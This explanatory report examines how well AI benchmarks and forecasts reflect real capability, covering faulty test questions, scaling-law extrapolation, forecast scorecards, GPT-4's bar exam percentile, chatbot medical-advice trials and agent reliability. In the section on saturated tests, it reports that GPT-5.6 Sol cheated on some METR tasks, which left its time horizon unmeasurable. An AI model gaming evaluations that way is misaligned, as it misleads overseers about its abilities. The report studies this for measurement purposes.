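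Estimates of how many questions are faulty need checking too. Stanford HAI reports that the share of invalid questions on nine popular benchmarks ranges from 2% to 42%, with GSM8K the highest. But its chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 questions flagged as most suspicious. A rate of 42% for the whole test is also hard to reconcile with the scores above 95% that top models had reached on GSM8K by 2024.

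### When scores hide ability

Faulty physics benchmarks have mostly made models look worse than they are. Ansari, Sun and colleagues had physicists review answers that six benchmarks had marked wrong (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026). On the three benchmarks drawn from public sources, only four of 152 answers marked wrong were real mistakes. In one case, the grading software gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6P/18.

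GPT-5.6 Sol's scores rose sharply after the corrections. The table shows the three benchmarks with questions written by experts: HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam; CMT-Benchmark, on condensed matter theory; and CritPt, on research-level physics.

| Benchmark | Original score | Corrected score | Questions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 116 of 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 49 of 50 |
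| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 54 of 70 |

The HLE-Physics result is the least convincing. The physicists reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt, and removing failed questions raises a score even if the model's answers stay the same. If the model had failed all 86 removed questions, their removal alone would raise its score from 47% to 82%. The corrected score is fair only if those questions were faulty, and nobody checked the questions the model had passed for faults.

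The evidence from CMT-Benchmark is stronger, because the physicists repaired 29 questions and removed only one. On CritPt, most of the rise came from the grading. Ansari and colleagues already measured 82.6% on the original versions of the 56 questions they reviewed. They had no access to the official answers and worked out their own, so they could not determine where the official grading went wrong.

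Faults like these can also hide progress. If 30% of a test's questions are impossible, a rise from 40% to 90% on the rest appears as a rise from 28% to 63%. Weak prompts and small budgets can also hide ability. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses.

Models that answer every question on a benchmark correctly get the same score, even if their abilities differ. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a way to measure some of these differences. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions to easy questions, and the researchers used its judgements to predict how well each model would do on harder ones. These predictions had about a fifth of the squared error of predictions based on the saturated scores alone. However, judge models calibrated on models from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models of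 early 2025, so the method may fail when a new kind of model appears.

### The argument that gains say little about reasoning

The researcher James Fodor made a broader case against benchmarks in early 2025, after o1 and o3 had achieved large gains. He argues that once developers compete on a test, they fit their models to it, and the score stops being a good measure of anything beyond the test. Similarly, coaching people for an IQ test raises their scores but makes the test a worse predictor of how they will do on other tasks.

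Fodor also objects that benchmark creators rarely show that a high score predicts success elsewhere. They tend to assume that a task requiring insight from people also requires it from models. For example, FrontierMath's creators say that its problems require deep understanding, but the test checks only the final answer, which a model might reach without that understanding.

Finally, Fodor cites experiments in which small changes to problems caused large drops in models' scores. Changing the names and numbers in school mathematics problems lowered scores by one to nine points. Adding irrelevant information lowered scores by up to 65 points, and by 17 points for o1-preview. Fodor concludes that models learn surface patterns that fit the training problems and often miss the underlying structure.

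The evidence on contamination and targeted training supports the first part of this argument, and the lack of evidence that scores predict anything beyond the benchmarks themselves remains a weakness. The experiments with altered problems are less persuasive today because they used models from 2024 or earlier. Even among those models, the reasoning model's score fell far less than the scores of the worst performers. A model can also improve at reasoning and still be easily distracted. If the gains were mostly artificial, newer models should do little better than old ones on problems written after the models were trained.

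### New problems and unsolved ones

Mathematics contests provide such problems every year. Models released before September 2024 scored under 10% on the HMMT contest of February 2025, while the best models a year later scored about 90%. The later models came out after the contest, so solutions in their training data could have helped them. But o1, which OpenAI released before the contest, already scored substantially higher than earlier models. Models may also have seen problems similar to those in a new contest, since Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online.

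The International Mathematical Olympiad requires full proofs, so a lucky final answer is not enough. Stanford HAI reports that the best AI result rose from 28 of 42 points in 2024 to 35 in 2025. In July 2026, two Chinese companies announced perfect scores on that year's problems, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Publicly available models were well behind the best result in 2025, when GPT-5 scored 16 points even though it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each problem. As contests become too easy, the MathArena platform has added other new material, which according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) includes statements from recent research papers that models must prove in the proof-checking language Lean.

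Previously unsolved problems are even better evidence, because the training data can't contain their solutions. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

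In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). This means that multiplying two large matrices, or tables of numbers, with n rows and n columns each takes about n^2.25 steps. Decades of research had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2, so the AI system could not have found the answer by repeating the prevailing view.

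The gains in mathematics are at least partly real, because neither memorized answers nor practice at multiple-choice tests can explain these results. The results are weaker evidence of broad ability. The public hears about the problems that AI solves but seldom about those it fails to solve, so the reported successes don't show how often it succeeds. Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI, because a developer can let a system make many attempts and keep whichever proof passes the checks.

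Success in mathematics doesn't necessarily carry over, even to neighbouring fields. Ansari and colleagues note that physics also requires people to model a situation and decide which assumptions are appropriate, so solving open mathematical problems doesn't by itself show that a model is equally good at physics. The contrast with mathematics is sharper on tasks without a clear right answer, such as designing AI evaluations, where METR found none of the models' attempts useful.

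## How well have past extrapolations predicted later results?

Forecasters have predicted the scores of future language models by calculating them from the computing power that will be used in training, by extending the trend in the best scores by release date, or by asking people with relevant experience, who usually start from a trend and adjust it. Predictions up to a year ahead have often been close. Those that missed were more often too low than too high, especially on tests where models had just begun to make progress.

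### From computing power to test scores

Training reduces a model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts text. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, and developers average this over a large amount of text. The average falls smoothly as models grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted this formula to it:

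loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of text, which no model can remove. For a model with GPT-3's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, the other two terms add up to 0.31. With ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text, which takes about 100 times as much computation, their sum falls to 0.16.

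Test scores can change more abruptly. The loss averages over every token in a text, but a score may depend on a single token and be all or nothing. On a multiple-choice question, a model that raises the probability of the right letter from 20% to 35% still gets no credit if a wrong letter has 40%, but a gain of a few more percentage points then gets it full credit.

Longer answers have a similar effect. Suppose the answer to a sum has five digits, the model must get all of them right, and its chance of getting any one digit right rises steadily with computing power:

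| Training compute | One digit right | All five digits right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 10 times | 50% | 3% |
| 100 times | 70% | 17% |
| 1,000 times | 85% | 44% |
| 10,000 times | 95% | 77% |

The gains on single digits shrink towards the end while the gains in the score keep growing. Someone who saw only the first two scores would have little reason to expect the last two.

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Finnveden (2020) examined the published results for eight sizes of GPT-3. On most kinds of task, scores rose with model size at a similar, fairly steady rate. On arithmetic and unscrambling words, scores hardly moved at first and then rose very fast. Wei and colleagues (2022) called such abilities "emergent", meaning that small models lack them, larger models have them, and nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the small models' results.

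In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the sudden jumps in benchmark scores came from the scoring rule. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, the models improved smoothly. This weakens the claim that something sudden happens inside large models, but the jumps still matter in practice, since a total with one wrong digit out of five is useless in accounting. For forecasting, it is better to predict a quantity that changes smoothly and then calculate the score from it.

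Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on the programming exercises in HumanEval from models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. It predicted the average logarithm of the chance of solving each problem, which changes smoothly even when that chance is tiny. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into groups by difficulty. The prediction for the group shown in its technical report was very accurate, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI also described a task on which results got worse as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

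OpenAI could train its small models in much the same way as GPT-4, but outsiders have to compare models that different companies trained differently. Working only from published results, Finnveden related GPT-3's scores to its loss, then used a scaling law to estimate the loss of larger models. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, and thought the predictions from the S-shaped curves were more likely to be too low than too high. He warned that such extrapolations get much less reliable the further they go beyond the data.

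*PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* (2022) added Google's PaLM to Finnveden's earlier graphs, and Finnveden added GPT-4 a year later. GPT-4 had published scores on only four of the benchmarks. One score was above the trend, two were below it and one was about as expected, but their average was on the trend, even though GPT-4 had used roughly 60 times as much computing power as GPT-3. Finnveden had already refitted the curves with PaLM's results and adopted a newer scaling law, so the result supports the method more than the original predictions.

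David Owen's study for Epoch AI, *How predictable is language model benchmark performance*, tested extrapolation on past data by fitting curves to the scores of weaker models and predicting those of stronger ones. When Owen extrapolated over a tenfold increase in computing power, the average error was 6 percentage points for the combined score on a large set of reasoning tasks, but 18 points for individual tasks. Combined scores are easier to predict because errors on individual tasks partly cancel out.

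Ruan and colleagues (2024) collected published scores for about 100 public models instead of training their own, and found that a few underlying capabilities accounted for most of the differences in scores. Within each family of models, capability rose steadily with the logarithm of computing power, although some families reached higher capability with the same amount. Ruan and colleagues could predict several supposedly emergent abilities from the results of weaker models, and GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests.

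### The best score a given amount of compute can buy

Two models pre-trained with the same amount of compute can score very differently, depending on their data and later training. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore estimated the score that 98% of models should fall below at each amount of pre-training compute, rather than the average score. This shows roughly what the best current methods can achieve. They used about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and tested another 2,400 themselves.

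The boundary is an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L × σ(a + b × log₁₀ C)

C is the number of arithmetic operations in pre-training, y₀ is the score at the bottom of the curve, and L is how far the score can rise. a and b set the curve's position and steepness. At 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's total, the boundary is 83% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. It is 54% on the hardest problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and 42% on GPQA.

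To see whether such boundaries last, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard's models into four periods ending in March 2025. They fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. The four were GPQA, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and two tests of reasoning.

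This means that between 96% and 100% of the newer models scored below the line, not that the predicted scores were off by less than two points. A line drawn far too high would also pass, because 100% of the models would fall below it, which is within that range. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a second measure that also counts how far each model is from the line. A model ten points above the line adds 49 times as much to the error as a model ten points below it. By this measure, the S-shaped curve did about a fifth better on later models than a flat line that ignored computing power.

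Each of these predictions reached only about three months ahead and covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already used, so they don't test what happens when a company trains a model larger than any before it. The 2,400 additional models allow a test over a longer period, since some came out as late as March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best of them still scored below the old boundary.

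Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept scoring above the line. Zhang and colleagues estimated the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models at the beginning and end of their data. It rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Part of both increases may come from training small models on more text, which uses more computing power without adding parameters, but the boundary in mathematics rose even at equal compute. Forecasting from computing power means assuming that training methods stay about as good as they were, and in mathematics they improved quickly.

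### A scorecard of dated forecasts

Outsiders seldom know how much computing power future models will use, so most forecasts give only a score and a date. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, whose research group had released MATH, paid professional forecasters on Hypermind to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) checks the first results. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) also covers the XPT, a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to AI experts and to "superforecasters", generalists with a strong forecasting record.

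Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* evaluates a survey in which 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), and Cotra also made individual forecasts of METR's time horizon. The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, included predictions of some benchmark scores.

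| What was forecast | Made | Forecast | Outcome | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score of larger GPT models (Finnveden) | 2020 | on trend | GPT-4 on trend on four tests | about right |
| MATH, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Aug 2021 | 12.7% | 50.3% | far too low |
| MMLU, June 2022 (Hypermind) | Aug 2021 | 57.1% | 68% | too low |
| MATH, 2024 (XPT superforecasters, first round) | mid-2022 | 95% sure of no more than 55% | 69.6% by June 2023 | too low |
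| Cybench, end of 2025 (survey) | around end of 2024 | 62% | 82% | too low |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 (survey) | around end of 2024 | 60% | 72.6% | too low |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 (survey) | around end of 2024 | 40% | 40.7% | about right |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 (survey) | around end of 2024 | 1.1 | 1.13 | about right |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 (survey) | around end of 2024 | 88% | 80.9% | too high |
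| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 (AI 2027) | Apr 2025 | 85% | 74.9% in August | too high |
| Time horizon, Aug 2025 (Greenblatt's fast case) | start of 2025 | 8 hours | 2 hours 17 minutes | too high |
| Time horizon, Nov 2026 (Greenblatt's revised rate) | Aug 2025 | 16 to 24 hours | about 40 hours | too low |
| Time horizon, end of 2026 (Cotra) | Jan 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November | too low |

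Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition tasks. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a strong human solution. The 40-hour outcome represents the working week that Faisal reported for recent models on METR's newer, longer tasks. Greenblatt predicted a doubling time of 170 days, which gives the range of 16 to 24 hours when applied to METR's original and revised estimates for GPT-5.

### Where forecasts ran low

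The largest error was on MATH, where the best score was only 6.9% when Steinhardt's contest opened. The forecasters didn't expect models to pass 50% until 2025, but Google's Minerva did so on 30 June 2022, the day the first forecast fell due. If Google had published a day later, that forecast would have seemed much more accurate and the next one less accurate.

Unlucky timing doesn't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and the 2022 result was already above the group's 75th percentile for 2026. One reader of Steinhardt's article observed that when a benchmark's scores are very low and few people have seriously attempted it, forecasters have reason to predict a wide range. Scores on LAMBADA, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release.

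Forecasters also gave too little weight to information they already had. In July 2022, the median Hypermind forecast for the next year's MMLU score was 72.5%. Steinhardt pointed out that combining two published methods should already give 74.2%. GPT-4 then scored 86.4%, far outside the range the forecasters had thought likely. That range was too narrow partly because Hypermind's software limited how wide they could make it.

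Steinhardt judged that AI experts did better than superforecasters in the XPT. In the first round, the superforecasters had not taken Minerva into account. Steinhardt's own forecasts and those of the public platform Metaculus did best. The 2023 MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast and the MMLU score at the 66th, so neither was a surprise. Steinhardt had expected gains from larger models and improved written reasoning, but forgot that developers would also train them on more data.

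By the 2025 survey, the general tendency to underestimate progress had weakened. On Cybench, some respondents didn't extend the trend, and others expected companies not to report high scores because these would suggest that their models were dangerous. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted the next year's results about as accurately as those who expected this later.

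The respondents predicted real-world consequences less accurately than test scores. They predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling a more accurate starting figure of $6.4 billion would have given only about $19 billion.

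### Where forecasts ran high

Forecasters expected models to reach the top of the scale on SWE-bench Verified too soon. Their median forecast was 88%, but the best score was 80.9%. OpenAI's o3 had just scored about 72%, and respondents argued that scores usually saturate quickly from there. Epoch AI was puzzled that scores stopped at 80.9% and doubted that faulty questions were the cause. But OpenAI's later audit implies a highest fair score of about 84%, so a model probably couldn't have reached 88% without inside knowledge. On RE-Bench, some people predicted scores above 1.82, the estimated theoretical maximum.

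Greenblatt's forecasts missed in both directions. At the start of 2025 he thought it plausible, though not his best guess, that much larger training runs would produce very fast progress, such as a horizon of eight hours by August. When GPT-5 fell well short of that, he predicted slower growth for the next two years and lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. A reader asked whether he was inferring too much from one model's release. Growth was then faster than his revised rate.

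Cotra revised a forecast in the other direction. In January 2026 Cotra's central forecast was a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within weeks METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra raised the forecast to over 100 hours. METR's estimate was very uncertain, but Cotra had other evidence, since Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time.

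The January forecast was too low, but the new one now looks too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months at METR's latest doubling time. Cotra's January forecast that the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 points by the end of the year has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September. The index depends less on a few long tasks than METR's measure does.

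### How errors grow with distance

A small mistake about the growth rate becomes a large forecasting error over time. Suppose the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, but a forecaster assumes it doubles every seven. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1.8 after six months, three after a year, and 29 after three years. The choice of curve also matters more the further ahead the forecast goes, as Epoch AI's comparison showed.

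Errors in forecasts of percentage scores behave differently because the scale ends at 100%. Someone who predicted in 2021 that models would score over 90% on MATH by 2030 could be right about that score and wrong about nearly all the scores before it. For a test that will saturate, forecasting when models will pass a fixed score is more informative. The Hypermind forecasters predicted that models would reach 50% on MATH about three years later than models actually did.

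Predicting a score is also much harder without earlier results on the same test. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, gave GPT-5 descriptions of tests with the names removed and asked it to estimate how GPT-4 or GPT-4o had scored. Its estimates were off by about 15 points on average. People can't easily judge from a description how difficult a task will be for a model. Seven doctoral students who tried 20 tests each were off by 19.6 points, barely better than the 21.7 points from guessing the average score every time. GPT-5 was better at telling which of two parts of a test would be harder.

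### The risk of remembering only the misses

The MATH forecast has become a standard and fair example of people underestimating AI. The same contest also tested whether image-recognition systems can resist deliberately misleading pictures, and progress there was slower than forecast, though most people who cite the contest leave this result out. Of all nine benchmark forecasts from the contest's first year and the 2025 survey, five were too low, two were about right and two were too high.

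Nine forecasts are too few to establish a reliable correction, such as adding ten points to every prediction. They also aren't independent, because one advance can raise several scores at once, as reasoning models did. The individual forecasts about time horizons are even less representative, because Greenblatt and Cotra both wrote about theirs after an unexpected result. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of forecasts with known outcomes among the field's main weaknesses. A fair record would cover every forecast that people registered in advance, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

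### When a test saturates before the forecast falls due

Some forecasts can't be clearly checked because the test has too few long tasks to measure the newest models. When METR measured Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, only five of METR's 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, so METR gave no precise time horizon above 16 hours. Forecasts of 24 hours and 100 hours would both have fitted the result.

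GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was even harder to estimate, because the model cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a horizon of about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours would be too high if the attempts counted as failures and too low otherwise.

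Longer tasks restored some of the scale but also changed what was being forecast. Cotra doubts that the time horizon will still be meaningful at several weeks, because a team of people can divide up a month's project. If agents can do the same, a group of models with 80-hour horizons might manage much longer projects. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring long tasks by how many days a whole team would need.

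Researchers can also get more information out of the old test. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, judge models compared newer and older models' correct solutions to easy questions to predict the newer models' abilities. A question counted as easy if the three best models of the previous half-year had all answered it correctly. Simpler clues, such as a solution's length and style, did not predict ability significantly better than the saturated scores did.

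For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judges' average squared error was 0.26, about a fifth of the error from using the saturated scores alone. This comparison favors the judges. Every model has a perfect score on the easy questions, so the score-based predictions gave each new model the average ability of the older ones, as if there had been no progress. A forecast that extended the trend would probably have had a smaller error than those predictions.

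The judges did best on coding and cybersecurity, the only fields where their advantage was statistically significant. In coding, they also beat the no-progress forecast for all six commercial models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, even though they could not see the models' reasoning. Their errors did not grow as new models moved further ahead of the old ones. In mathematics and science, though, they did not beat the no-progress forecast in four of the ten half-years tested.

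They severely underestimated the first reasoning models. In mathematics, the average squared error was 0.24 for three models of the older kind and 6.2 for five reasoning models. Hiding the written reasoning from the judges reduced the error only to about 3.4, so the unfamiliar format explains at most part of it.

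## Why does passing a test not establish competence at a job?

Even with a perfect forecast of a model's next test score, an employer would not know what work the model can do. Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of tax questions, and someone concludes that it can prepare tax returns. That conclusion holds only if the test samples the tasks of the job, which include noticing that a client has forgotten to mention a second income. The scoring also has to reflect how much each mistake matters in the job, but with one point per question, a trivial slip loses as many points as a mistake that leads to a fine. The test conditions have to match those of the job, where clients seldom set out all the relevant facts clearly. Finally, the model has to succeed often enough. If it gets each of 20 entries on a return right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, only about 12% of its returns will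 be free of mistakes.

None of these problems involves contamination or faulty questions, so even a clean score can mislead people about work.

### Construct validity in 445 benchmarks

Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for qualities nobody can observe directly, such as personality. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) applied it to language models in *Measuring what Matters*. They used keywords and a language model to narrow 46,114 papers from six leading conferences down to 445 benchmarks, then had 29 experts review them.

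The reviewers distinguished between the ability a benchmark is meant to measure, the task that stands in for it, and the rule for scoring the task. In GSM8K, for example, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is solving school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the official one. A benchmark can go wrong at any of these points.

| What the reviewers found | Share of benchmarks |
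|---|---|
| The paper defines the ability it sets out to measure | 78.2% |
| The definition is contested (among papers that give one) | 47.8% |
| The tasks are complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| All the tasks come from data that happened to be available | 12.3% |
| Scoring relies at least partly on exact matches | 81.3% |
| The paper compares results using statistical tests or margins of error | 16.0% |
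| The paper offers evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| The paper compares the test with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Few benchmarks test complete real-world tasks, and this matters most for claims about jobs. One of the few tasks they do test is writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language. Convenient data can also distort a test in ways that are easy to miss. The AIME mathematics contest forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle by hand, and a good score doesn't predict how well a model will handle larger numbers.

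The percentages are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also ends with papers from 2024, so it misses the newer agent benchmarks, some of which are closer to real work. A paper that offers no evidence of validity may still describe a good test, but the review shows that readers usually can't tell whether it does.

### GPT-4's bar exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with "a score around the top 10% of test takers". Newspapers and legal scholars widely repeated the claim. The exam was the Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers. It has 200 multiple-choice questions and eight written tasks, and each half is worth 200 points. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400, with 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half.

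The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not explain where its figure came from. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that it roughly matched a chart for the February sitting in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than first-time candidates. Martínez therefore compared the same GPT-4 score with other groups:

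| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The figure of 45 in the last row compares GPT-4 only with first-time candidates who pass. About 62% of all first-time candidates score below GPT-4's 298, and 31% score below 270, the usual pass mark. That leaves 69 of every 100 who pass, of whom 31 score below GPT-4, or 45%. Martínez's abstract gives 48%, which is the result for a score of 300. The calculation assumes that scores follow a normal curve, so a difference of three percentage points means little.

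GPT-4's written score is also doubtful. The lawyers who graded its answers had no official marking scheme and no training as bar examiners, and they did not grade blind at first. They compared the answers with examples of good work from Maryland, without knowing what marks those examples had received. If they graded nine points too generously, GPT-4's written answers would rank below the 5th percentile of candidates who passed, instead of at the 15th.

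Martínez did reproduce the multiple-choice result, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. But the score depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare request to answer the question, and 79.5% with worked examples and detailed instructions. Among people who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam, since it scored 28 points above the usual pass mark. It also did far better than GPT-3.5, which scored around the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates. The mistake was to treat a rank among exam candidates as a rank among lawyers.

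Even a correct percentile on the bar exam would not measure how well GPT-4 could practice law. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions are unlike the work lawyers do for clients. The written tasks are closer to that work, and GPT-4 did worst on them. People take the exam without books, while a model can draw on the huge amount of legal text in its training data. Even for a person, a high score is little evidence of skill as a lawyer, because candidates only need to pass and have no professional reason to aim higher.

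GPT-4 is now more than three years old, and current models would very probably score much higher. A higher score would improve the percentile, but the exam would still not match the job.

### Medical advice that did not reach the patient

A model can also have the knowledge a job requires and still fail because its users don't get that knowledge out of it. Bean, who led the review of benchmarks, tested this with colleagues in a randomized trial published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the researchers wrote scenarios about ten medical conditions and first gave them directly to three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then asked members of the public to work through the scenarios using either a chatbot or, in the control group, an internet search.

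On their own, the models identified the condition in 94.9% of scenarios. Of the 1,298 participants, those who used the same models identified it in fewer than 34.5% of cases, according to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026). They chose the right course of action about 44% of the time. Daily Sabah's *AI chatbots no better than traditional sources for health advice* reports that they did no better than the control group. Participants often left out relevant details. Some had trouble interpreting the possibilities the chatbot offered, and others misunderstood or ignored its advice.

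The 60-point gap is therefore mostly a failure of communication. Greater knowledge could hardly have helped, because the models were already right 95% of the time when they had all the facts. To narrow the gap, a newer model would have to be better at finding out what the user had left out and at explaining what to do. We can learn little from the trial about what current models know, because all three models date from 2024 and none is a reasoning model. The participants were also acting out written scenarios, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms better or worse.

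#### Tests of newer models

The trial closest to a replication compares the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine. Syfrah, a site that republishes trial registrations, lists a target of 6,360 participants and marks the trial as completed. The same researchers also planned to test four models and 33 experienced doctors on the same cases, which would show how much of any gap comes from the users.

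Other recent studies have tested newer models without members of the public. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four short scripts in which a patient opens with a vague message. One begins, roughly, "throwing up, maybe food poisoning". The patient mentions diabetes and a skipped insulin injection only later, which together with the other symptoms suggest a dangerous complication. None of the models initially asked about chronic illness or regular medication, and all of them gave advice suited to an upset stomach.

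In nine of the 12 combinations of model and script, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. A short instruction to ask first reduced this to zero, but only one of the three models then asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case. The models handled explicit dangers much better. Without the instruction, they corrected a patient's stated unsafe plan, such as going to sleep, in eight of nine cases. Because each combination was run only once, the study can show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

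Doctors get much of their diagnostic information from the stage that these scripts test. Hua and colleagues cite a 1975 study in which the referral letter and the patient's history alone led to the eventual diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. Exam questions start after somebody has gathered this information. An evaluation of 21 models at the hospital group Mass General Brigham found a similar weakness. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that every model named the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but that the models were poor at listing the possible explanations a doctor should consider early on.

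An artificial test can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* found that OpenAI's health product recommended waiting a day or two in more than half of emergency cases. In reply, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five newer models and found them 6.4 points more accurate when the questions read like messages from patients instead of exam items.

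The most encouraging result comes from a clinic where Google's AMIE, a system built for medical conversations, took histories by text chat from patients with urgent concerns. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses and its treatment plans were similar in overall quality to those of the clinic's doctors, although it had no access to medical records. The study was a small first step towards showing safety, but it suggests that the gap found with a general chatbot from 2024 in the other 2026 trial isn't inherent in language models, and that a system designed to question patients may avoid it.

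### How much reliability costs

A model that can do a task may still do it too unreliably for paid work. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord proposed a simple way to estimate the cost of higher standards. Suppose an agent runs the same small risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, counting in the minutes a person would need. If it completes half of all one-day tasks, it will complete only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both Monday and Tuesday. For an agent with a 50% horizon of h, the chance of completing a task of length t is

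p = (1/2)^(t/h)

Solving for t gives the longest task that the agent can complete at a required success rate:

t = h × ln(p) / ln(1/2)

The table applies this to a 40-hour horizon, about what the best recent models reach on METR's tasks. The last two columns show how long it would take models to go from completing a task half the time to completing it at the higher rate.

| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Task length | Wait if horizons double every 7 months | Wait if they double every 3.6 months |
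|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 13 hours | 11 months | 6 months |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 6 hours | 19 months | 10 months |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 35 minutes | 43 months | 22 months |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 3.5 minutes | 66 months | 34 months |

Suppose an agent completes half of the tasks that take 40 hours, and its risk of failure is constant throughout a task. Someone who needs it to succeed 99 times in 100 can then use it only for tasks of about half an hour. Ord thought a constant risk would suggest that long tasks consist of many steps, that a mistake at any step ruins the whole task, and that agents seldom recover. People seemed to do better on long tasks than a constant risk would predict. In METR's data, they completed about half of the tasks lasting an hour and a half. A constant risk would then imply a success rate of about 0.4% at 12 hours, but they still completed more than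 20%.

#### Does the risk stay constant?

Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the risk fell during the task for every model. Hamilton's curve adds one number, k, to the formula:

p = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

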